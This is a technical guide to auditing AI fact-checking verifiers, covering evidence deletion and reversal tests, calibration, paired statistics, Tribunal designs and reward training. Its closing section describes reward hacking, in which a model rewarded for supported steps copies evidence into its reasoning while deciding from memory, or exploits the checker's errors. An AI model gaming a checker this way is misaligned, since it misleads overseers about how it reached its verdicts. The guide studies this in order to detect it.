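One of their findings holds under both measures they applied. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning texts cut the decisiveness of its wording on graduate-level questions from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly. The model had learned to write "wait" and "let me check" without becoming less certain. A reader who takes such hesitation in a verifier's reasoning as a sign of doubtful evidence could easily be mistaken. The kind of instructions that had improved agreement in other models made almost no difference to reasoning models.

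Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the internal activity of three families of small open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in that activity tracked how often the model would get a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction tracked the confidence it would state. The two were almost perpendicular, which suggests that the model had useful information about its own accuracy but mostly didn't use it when stating a number. (The angle alone isn't conclusive, because two perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings when the underlying activity is correlated.)

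In a related comparison, asking for an answer and a confidence together made things worse. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were weakly aligned (up to +0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed (down to −0.63) when it also solved the problem. This suggests asking for confidence in a separate call. But Ishii and colleagues found that splitting their combined prompt into separate steps made answer confidence worse at picking out errors. The two studies used different models, and only one directly measured the effect on the stated numbers, so an auditor should test both approaches on the verifier being audited.

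Making a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence doesn't ground either of them in the evidence. Suppose a verifier answers "supported" to the Queen claim in 20 runs out of 20, without hedging. Its agreement score is 1. Someone then deletes the sentence about London, and the verifier gives the same 20 unhedged answers, so its score is still 1. Both times, the stated confidence accurately reports the model's internal state, but that state comes from memory.

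Miao and Ungar's repair has the same limit. It reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Miao and Ungar fitted that estimate on questions without any supplied passages, so it measures how well the model can answer from memory. With this repair, a verifier's stated confidence could match its internal estimate and be well calibrated, yet still reflect its memory rather than the evidence supplied.

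An auditor should therefore measure both stated confidence and internal confidence, such as agreement across repeated runs, before and after removing the evidence. If the runs start to disagree but the stated number stays at 0.95, the verifier needs a better way of reporting its uncertainty. If neither measure changes in an evidence-only task, better reporting won't help, because the evidence isn't affecting the verdict.

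## Combining the tests into one diagnosis

No single test can settle whether a verifier's answers are based on its evidence. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that faithfulness has no gold standard, because nobody has an independent record of how a model reached its answer. Every measure is therefore a proxy, so auditors can learn more by running several tests on the same claims and comparing the results for each claim.

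### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. An auditor has 300 claims, of which the evidence supports half and refutes half. The task is evidence-only. The run without evidence is the forced version of the claim-only test.

| Run | Result | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 270 right (90%) | 0.93 |
| No evidence | 225 right (75%) | 0.90 |
| Decisive evidence deleted | 120 directional verdicts kept (40%) | – |
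| Evidence reversed | 210 verdicts follow it (70%) | – |

Evidence raised the verifier's accuracy by 15 points, or a net 45 claims. The totals imply that the number of claims it got right both with and without evidence is between 195 and 225. Because it got these claims right either way, we can't tell from the first two runs where those verdicts came from.

The verifier should abstain when the decisive evidence is removed, but it keeps its verdict on 120 of 300 claims, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. This interval covers only sampling error. If human readers found that 48 of the 120 shortened documents on which the verifier kept its verdict still settled the claim, the rate of unjustified verdicts would be 24%, far outside the interval.

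The reversed evidence is more informative once the auditor sorts the claims by their claim-only verdicts.

| Verdict without evidence | Claims | Followed the reversal | Did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 225 | 145 | 80 (36%) |
| Wrong | 75 | 65 | 10 (13%) |

If careless reading caused the 90 failures, the two rows should have similar failure rates, with 67 or 68 failures in the top row and 22 or 23 in the bottom one. Instead, the failures are concentrated in the top row, where the reversed evidence contradicts the verifier's claim-only verdict. In the bottom row, the evidence and that verdict agree, so relying on memory would not cause a failure. The 13% failure rate there is a rough estimate of how often other causes, such as misreading, produce failures. At that rate, the top row would have 30 failures, which leaves about 50 that memory could explain. The difference between the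 rows is 22 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 12 to 32.

A single forced run probably understates the contrast, because some of the 225 right verdicts were lucky guesses. If the verifier had learned the answers to half of the claims and guessed on the rest, 150 of the right verdicts would come from what it had learned and 75 from lucky guesses. If it failed to follow the reversal on 13% of those lucky guesses too, its failure rate on the claims it had learned would be 70 out of 150, or 47%.

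The remaining explanation is that the two rows contain different kinds of claims. A model is more likely to know facts about famous subjects, and a false edit about a famous subject may be less plausible or leave more traces of the true fact elsewhere in the document. These flaws could produce the whole contrast if they caused about 50 extra failures in the top row. To check, people who don't know the verifier's verdicts should label these flaws in the edited documents from both rows.

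A verifier that habitually answers "refuted" could also produce the contrast. It would get many refuted claims right without evidence, and would still answer "refuted" when the evidence was reversed. This is a realistic worry, since Sun and colleagues found that most of the claims their models judged correctly and consistently from memory were refuted ones. The auditor should therefore compare the rows separately for supported and refuted claims.

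If the contrast survives both checks, repeating the claim-only run ten times would help confirm that memory is the cause. If it is, claims that the verifier gets right every time should resist reversal most. Not finding this pattern would not rule memory out, because stable beliefs were more resistant in only some of the models tested with PAVE.

With full evidence, the average confidence of 0.93 is within sampling error of the 90% accuracy. Without evidence, accuracy falls to 75% but confidence only to 0.90, so the verifier is overconfident by 15 points. Most likely, the verifier reads its evidence on most claims but uses memory to fill gaps and sometimes to override a passage, and its confidence gives little warning of either. An ordinary evaluation would have missed these problems and reported 90% accuracy and good average calibration.

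### Patterns and the faults they suggest

| Results | Fault suggested | Main alternative or next check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict resists reversed evidence mainly where the claim-only verdict was right | Memory overrides the evidence | Worse edits on well-known claims, or a habit of answering "refuted" |
| Verdict survives deletion and matches a stable claim-only verdict | Memory fills the gap | Good evidence left in the document |
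| Citation moves to a passage that shares words with the claim but doesn't support it | Surface matching | Planted words that look like partial support |
| Verdict changes after a paraphrase or reordering | Surface matching | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Verdict survives deletion even where repeated claim-only verdicts disagree | Unwarranted commitment | Good evidence left in the document |
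| Verifier describes the evidence as two-sided but takes a side | Unwarranted commitment | A prompt that leaves "conflicting" undefined |
| Accuracy falls without evidence but confidence doesn't | Ungrounded confidence | Check the probability of one fixed label |
| High claim-only score, small gain, reversed evidence followed | None shown | The verifier may know the answers and still read the evidence |
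| Verifier abstains after deletion but resists reversed evidence | Ambiguous | It may notice missing sentences without weighing facts, or the edits may be faulty |
| Retrieved passages lower accuracy | Ambiguous | The passages may distract the verifier, or abstaining may be correct |

A system can reach the correct label by matching surface features of the text. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system in which several roles, all played by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to agree on quoted evidence. When the real evidence was withheld, the system refuted the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, but it shared only the number with the claim.

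In the same experiment, the model on its own gave 43 definite verdicts without the annotated evidence, and 27 of them matched the correct label. The matches could come from memory or from substitute passages that happened to be relevant to the claim, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat all 43 verdicts as errors.

### Comparing runs on the same claims

Every test in the audit compares two runs, and the comparison should use the same claims in both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference for each question and then the standard error of those differences. For verdicts scored as right or wrong, let b be the number of claims that only the first run gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, out of n. Then

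difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the invented audit, if evidence corrected 45 verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, the gain is 15 points, plus or minus 4.0. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen that margin to 6.0 points. The report should give the number of verdicts corrected (b) and the number spoiled (c) as well as the net gain.

The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume that the claims are independent, which fails when several come from one document. A bootstrap can handle this by drawing documents at random with replacement, keeping each document's claims together, and recomputing the result. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Khan and Bhuyan resampled whole questions because one answer could contain up to seven of the statements they tested. Miller found that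 the standard error on one reading-comprehension test tripled after allowing for questions that shared a passage. If the 300 invented claims came from 60 documents with five claims each, and outcomes within a document correlated at 0.25, the interval around 40% persistence would widen from ±5.5 to ±7.8 points.

### Measuring the noise

Verdicts also change when nothing relevant has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two samples from the same model and checks that the measured difference is about zero. An auditor can make the same check by running the full-evidence condition twice. Pavlíček and colleagues found that verdicts on 8% of claims switched between right and wrong when they replaced one reading of the evidence with a majority vote over five reordered readings. An edit that changes only 8% of a verifier's results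 may therefore have had no effect of its own.

Kaplan also trains models on known amounts of harmful advice, to check that the instrument detects a change when one exists. Someone auditing a verifier could run a similar check with less work, by replacing a random fifth of the verdicts with claim-only verdicts and seeing whether the tests detect the substitution.

Averaging several runs per claim reduces the noise. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero instead, unless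 the verifier will run that way in practice, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions, which averaging runs can't remove.

Repeating one prompt still doesn't show how much its wording affects the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out variation from choices such as the prompt's phrasing and the scoring model. A small pilot with several wordings of the prompt can show how much wording matters for a particular verifier.

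### Several tests and enough claims

An audit with eight independent tests has about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. To correct for this with Holm's method, the auditor sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if only chance were at work. The smallest must be below 0.05 / 8, the next below 0.05 / 7, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies this correction to every comparison between models, so people can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

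The auditor should also write down the main tests before looking at the results. The contrast between 36% and 13% is less convincing if someone found it after trying twenty ways to divide the claims, and it then needs testing on new claims. Kaplan similarly chose two traits because they had shifted most in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for them.

The number of claims needed depends on how many results change between the two runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, a paired comparison needs roughly

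n = 7.85 × s / δ²

where s is the share of claims that change between right and wrong, in either direction. This is a simplified form of Miller's formula. If a fifth of the claims change, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 claims, and detecting 3 points takes about 1,740. With 300 claims, the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points, which agrees with the figure that Pavlíček and colleagues calculated for their own sample.

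Comparing different groups of claims takes more data. In the worked audit, the model misjudged only 75 claims when it saw the claim alone, so the audit could reliably detect a difference between the two rows only if it was at least about 17 points. Adding claims that the model can't judge from memory would help more than adding well-known ones.

### What requires access to the model's internals

An ordinary text interface is enough for all four runs in the worked audit, and for planting words, swapping labels on the evidence, asking for a stated confidence and measuring agreement across runs. Some methods, including ContextCite, also need token probabilities. Editing a verifier's reasons requires an interface that lets the model continue from inserted text.

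Internal activity could help show whether a verifier used the evidence when it gets a claim right both with and without it, since these are the cases where its answers reveal least about this. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier on internal activity to distinguish answers that came from memory from answers that came from a passage. They created examples of memory use by deleting from the passage a name the model could supply from memory, and examples of passage use by leaving in a name it couldn't. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while classifiers given only the text reached about 0.65 to 0.68.

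But each training example had only one available source. When a verifier has both the passage and the memory, the classifier may detect that a source is available rather than that the model used it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar limitation of its own method, which finds average internal differences between familiar and unfamiliar documents but can't show which source produced a given answer.

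In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model reports whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge. After the model had answered, but before asking about the source, they altered its cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the model's report. Replacing the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document changed the report in every eligible case. The report therefore depends on a trace left over from answering and is more than a guess based on rereading the document. But that trace may record only that a relevant document was present, and the experiment doesn't establish that such reports are generally accurate, so asking the verifier for its source can't replace the deletion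 and reversal tests.

### A minimum report

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and reach a different diagnosis from the same numbers. That requires at least the following:

- **The verifier:** the exact model version, full prompt, randomness setting and whether reasoning was on. Kaplan found that reasoning could almost entirely hide a change in a model's behavior that appeared when reasoning was off.
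- **The task:** whether the verifier had to judge only from the evidence or could use its memory.
- **The claims:** their source and dates, the number of claims and documents, and the count for each correct label.
- **The edits:** how the auditor deleted or reversed evidence, who checked the results, and how many edits failed the check.
- **The results:** counts for every run, divided by the claim-only verdict, with abstentions and unusable answers listed separately.
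- **The confidence:** its source, and its average beside accuracy both with and without evidence, along with a measure of discrimination.
- **The uncertainty:** intervals, the result of repeating an unchanged run, the number of tests, and the smallest difference the audit could have detected.
- **The scoring rule:** especially for deciding whether written reasons acknowledge a cue. The three classifiers that Young compared differed by as much as 43.4 points on one type of cue.

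## Repairing a verifier once the fault is known

A repair can change how much a verifier's verdicts depend on the evidence, how often they are right, how well its confidence fits the evidence, or only how often it abstains. More abstention can look like an improvement on the other measures, so an auditor should rerun the test that found the fault and also run one in which abstaining is the wrong answer.

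| Fault | Repair to try | Result that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Memory fills gaps or overrides the evidence | Training on documents with the evidence removed or reversed | Verdicts follow reversed evidence even on claims the model knows |
| Cited passages don't support the claim | A separate support check | Human readers find fewer unsupported citations |
| Verifier takes sides on unsettled claims | Clearer label definitions or a rule for abstaining | Fewer unjustified verdicts, with few correct ones lost |
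| Confidence is too high on average | Recalibration on labeled claims | Lower calibration error on new claims |
| Confidence ignores the evidence | Repairing the verdict's dependence first | Confidence falls when the decisive sentence is gone |
| The search returns poor passages | A better search | Accuracy approaches the score with gold evidence |

Of the repairs in earlier sections, REAL is aimed most directly at the first fault. In it, Deng and colleagues train on documents with the evidence removed. Using the stability of answers to choose between memory and evidence suits only truth-seeking tasks. VERDI estimates confidence from the written reasons but doesn't change the verdict. Rewarding search agents only for right answers didn't detectably improve their citations.

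### Larger models, repeated calls and a Tribunal

More computation is the obvious thing to try first. Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways of adding it on 300 AVeriTeC claims: using a larger model, asking the same model five times, and dividing the work among several roles. For each claim, every method received the same passages, a mix of the annotators' evidence and passages written for other claims. The set had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 conflicting, so a program that always gave one answer would score at most 35%.

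They call the version with roles a Tribunal. It works as follows:

1. Two proposers, an advocate and a challenger, read the claim and passages separately. Each quotes text that it takes to support or refute the claim.
2. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the surviving quotations without seeing who proposed them or what they were meant to show. It decides whether each one shows that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
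4. The program accepts a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it. The accepted findings determine the verdict, and if there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The Tribunal can work alone or with a single judge, whose verdict stands unless the Tribunal reaches one of its own. The judges and the vote in the table use the open model Qwen 3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters.

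| Method | Right, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B judge with Tribunal replacements | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |
| Tribunal alone (six versions) | 153–164 | 16,510–17,876 | 111–299 |

The vote gained 3.3 points over a single reading (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), and the Tribunal replacements gained 3.0 (95% interval 0.0 to 6.0). Both gains are small and took about five times as many tokens. Repetition may not help when the evidence is worse. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, which used retrieved web pages, a single verdict was right on 50 of 100 claims and a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48.

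On its own, the Tribunal lost to the small judge because it abstained on almost half of the claims. The all-9B version reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 78% of them, slightly better than the judge's 75% on 203. But it abstained on 132 others, and the judge was right on 63 of those. Some of the abstentions came from the program's rules. For example, one claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages put the share between 8% and 11%. Both Qwen judges refuted the claim, but all six Tribunals abstained. In the version the researchers describe in detail, the proposers and the auditor agreed that the claim was false, but the program blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a period for the comparison.

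The larger judge's lower score also came mainly from answers of "not enough evidence", which it gave on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the passage described the crime and the sentence without the names. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported". The 27B judge answered "not enough evidence", which is arguably correct under the prompt, since the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran every model in a compressed form with reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general. It does show that replacing a verifier with a larger one can lower the score without any loss in reading comprehension.

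Given only the passages written for other claims, the four methods that the researchers tested this way still took a side on 7% to 14% of the claims. The all-9B Tribunal did so on 38 claims and a Tribunal with 9B proposers and a 27B auditor on 25, compared with 43 for the 9B judge and 21 for the 27B judge. At first sight the larger model depends more on evidence. But it also took a side less often when the evidence was there, on 146 claims compared with 203. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general reluctance to respond:

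d′ = z(share decided with evidence) − z(share decided without it)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. From the published counts, d′ is 1.5 for the 9B judge, 1.4 for the 27B judge, and 1.3 and 1.4 for the two Tribunals. By this measure, neither the larger model nor the Tribunal was any better at recognizing that the evidence was missing. They were only more cautious, which is also how Pavlíček and colleagues read the results. (Some of the substitute passages may have been relevant after all.)

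The choice of auditor mattered much more than the choice of proposers. Switching the proposers' model changed whether the outcome was right on 8% to 10% of claims, about as much as reordering the passages did for a judge. Switching the auditor between 9B and 27B changed it on about 20%. An auditor from another company was not detectably more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

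Replacement raised the score most when the cautious 27B judge was paired with a Tribunal whose auditor was the more decisive 9B model. The judge's score rose from 156 to 186, matching the 9B judge's score alone. But in every version, replacements also overturned six to eight verdicts that the judge had got right.

### What a quotation check establishes

The Tribunal's program checks that the quoted words appear in the passage. This rules out invented quotations, but the all-9B Tribunal still refuted a claim about vegans with a real quotation about a prank website.

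In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often real quotations fail to support the claims they accompany. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic medical questions from clinical guidelines, with instructions to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, allowing for small formatting differences. Another model then judged whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators on 70 cases (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

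Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Nearly all the claims that fell short were partly supported. In one answer, Claude wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Claude's sentences tended to be longer, and longer sentences need more support, but Claude also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotations must cover every point helped most of them but did not close the gap.

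Most of the missing support was in the text the models had read. When the researchers had a model search the same guideline sections for more evidence, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. This repair is useful to a doctor who wants to check an answer, but a citation added afterward can't show where the answer came from. Zhang and colleagues studied how easily readers can verify an answer and didn't test what produced it.

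### Pipelines that check support, calibrate and abstain

A pipeline can use separate components to check support and estimate confidence. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes one that retrieves paragraphs from Wikipedia. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters then writes 16 candidate answers, each from a random selection of those paragraphs. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another, scores the candidates. A calibrator estimates confidence from this support score and other features, such as agreement among the candidates. If the support score is below 0.55 or the confidence is below 0.60, the system answers "uncertain".

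The table shows what happened on FEVER when Dixit and Pandey removed one component at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 84.71% | 0.083 | 0.0125 |
| No preference training | 83.02% | 0.091 | 0.0138 |
| One candidate instead of 16 | 78.78% | 0.088 | 0.0133 |
| No calibrator | 77.48% | 0.161 | 0.0312 |
| No selection by the support checker | 76.24% | 0.093 | 0.0140 |
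| Original model without the pipeline | 74.54% | 0.095 | 0.0143 |

Removing the calibrator lowers accuracy as well as calibration, because the calibrator helps determine which candidate wins and when the system abstains. Dixit and Pandey's table doesn't show how well the support checker would do alone, because the eight scores for the "NLI-only" version are identical to those for the original model. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

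FEVER accuracy doesn't show whether the pipeline's verdicts depend on its evidence. The results on VitaminC, which has contrasting pairs of sentences, could have shown this, but the published figures are inconsistent. An accuracy of 99.78% with an ECE of 0.0077 implies an average confidence of at least 99%, which would keep the Brier score below about 0.013, but the paper reports 0.073. Dixit and Pandey also describe a system that receives only the claim and finds its own evidence. Such a system couldn't answer correctly for both sentences in a pair without seeing them.

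Their reading of 250 errors is more informative. The largest group came from retrieval, most often because the search had returned a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The pipeline was most overconfident on these errors. An NLI model that compares a claim with a passage about the wrong person may well score the claim as supported, and a calibrator that depends on the same support score doesn't fix this.

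Yang's selective fact-checker collects a chain of evidence from web searches, academic papers and computer code, and lets the model decide when to abstain. It abstained on six of 95 claims and made no fewer errors than a simpler search system. Evidence could have improved accuracy only slightly on this test, since GPT-5.4 judged 92 of the 95 claims correctly without tools. Five of the six abstentions involved evidence the system had rated as ordinary web material, which Yang takes as a sign of suitable caution. But the system assigned those ratings itself, and it gave the same rating to most of the claims it answered. Yang measured accuracy, coverage and calibration, but never removed or changed the evidence.

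An abstention can also start a search for more evidence. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 write out its reasoning on 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions and then judge each option as true, false or unknown. Whenever the model answered "unknown", the system looked up that option in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and judged all of the question's options again. Accuracy on the 3,996 options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

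Ranjan and colleagues credit the definitions for the gain, because asking again without them gained only 0.2 points in a smaller test. The counts make this less certain. Only 95 options were "unknown" at first, and the second pass got 64 of them right, but the total gain was about 168 options. More than 100 of the corrections were therefore to options the system had looked nothing up for. The published prompt for the second pass also includes an instruction to compare the options and the information that exactly one is correct, which would help by itself. The smaller test covered only 100 questions, and at the full test's rate, at most about ten of them would have triggered a second pass.

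### Rewarding supported steps

Training can also reward the steps that lead to a verdict. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to write questions about a claim, search for answers and then give a verdict. They compared rewarding only the right verdict with also rewarding questions and answers that resembled those of the AVeriTeC annotators, as measured by METEOR, a score based mainly on shared words. The extra rewards raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.2% to 70.3%, and the three other models gained 3.6 to 7.4 points. Without the extra rewards, the models barely beat always answering "refuted", which is the right verdict for about three in five AVeriTeC claims.

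The extra rewards improved accuracy. It is less clear whether they improved the use of evidence, because METEOR is also one of the paper's measures of success. A model can raise its METEOR score by learning how annotators phrase things, and an answer can share most of its words with the annotators' answer while getting the decisive number wrong. The study didn't test whether verdicts change when the retrieved evidence changes.

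*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards support more directly, on questions that require combining several documents. A checking model decides whether each reasoning step uses only the annotated evidence. The method credits only the supported steps in attempts that score above their group's average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in attempts that score below it.

The reward for the final answer depends on how the model did before training. If it got a share x₀ of the questions right and a share y₀ wrong, a right answer earns y₀, a wrong one costs x₀, and needlessly declining to answer earns nothing. On an answerable question, a guess with probability p of being right therefore pays only if

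p × y₀ > (1 − p) × x₀, or p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Qwen2.5-7B was initially right 59.2% of the time and wrong 16.3% of the time on the training dataset, so by those figures it should answer only when it is at least 78% sure. This part of the method mostly affects whether the model abstains.

Gui and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average percentages across three question sets. In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer questions it could have answered.

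| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| With the new answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| With step credit | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| With both | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Step credit alone lowered correctness by five points. Both parts together halved the errors with almost no loss of correctness. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while two methods that rewarded only the outcome did not raise it meaningfully. Training rewarded that share, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked as designed. Support also improved on math problems outside the training data, which is a better sign. For those problems, a model compared the steps with reference solutions.

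"Faithful" in this paper means that the evidence supports a step, not that the step produced the answer. For some questions, the researchers had removed a necessary document, so the right response was to decline. This makes the study more relevant to dependence on evidence than one that measures only accuracy with complete documents. But the table combines results for both kinds of question, so it doesn't show separately how the model responds to a missing document.

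### Learning to satisfy the checker

A model rewarded for supported steps can earn the reward without using the evidence. If it has memorized where Queen formed, it could copy sentence 1 into its reasoning, get full credit for a supported step, and take its verdict from memory. The model can also learn from the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts passages about the wrong person whenever the name matches, training will reward the model for finding such passages. *EvidenceRL* (2026) combines rewards for correct answers and the right format with an NLI model's score for whether the evidence supports the reasoning, so a model could learn from errors in that score in the same way.

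Some designs close particular loopholes. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives a search agent credit for each piece of evidence only the first time it appears, so the agent can't earn more by retrieving the same piece again. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed rules and solvers to check the steps, so there is no language-model checker to persuade during training. For claim verification, a program can check a date, a sum or the wording of a quotation, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually still requires judgment.

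The auditor should therefore keep at least one test out of the training. People or a different checking model could read a sample of the steps, and the auditor could reverse the evidence for new claims that the model can already judge correctly from memory. If the share of supported steps has risen but verdicts follow the reversed evidence no more often than before, the model has learned to write better-supported reasons without relying on them more.
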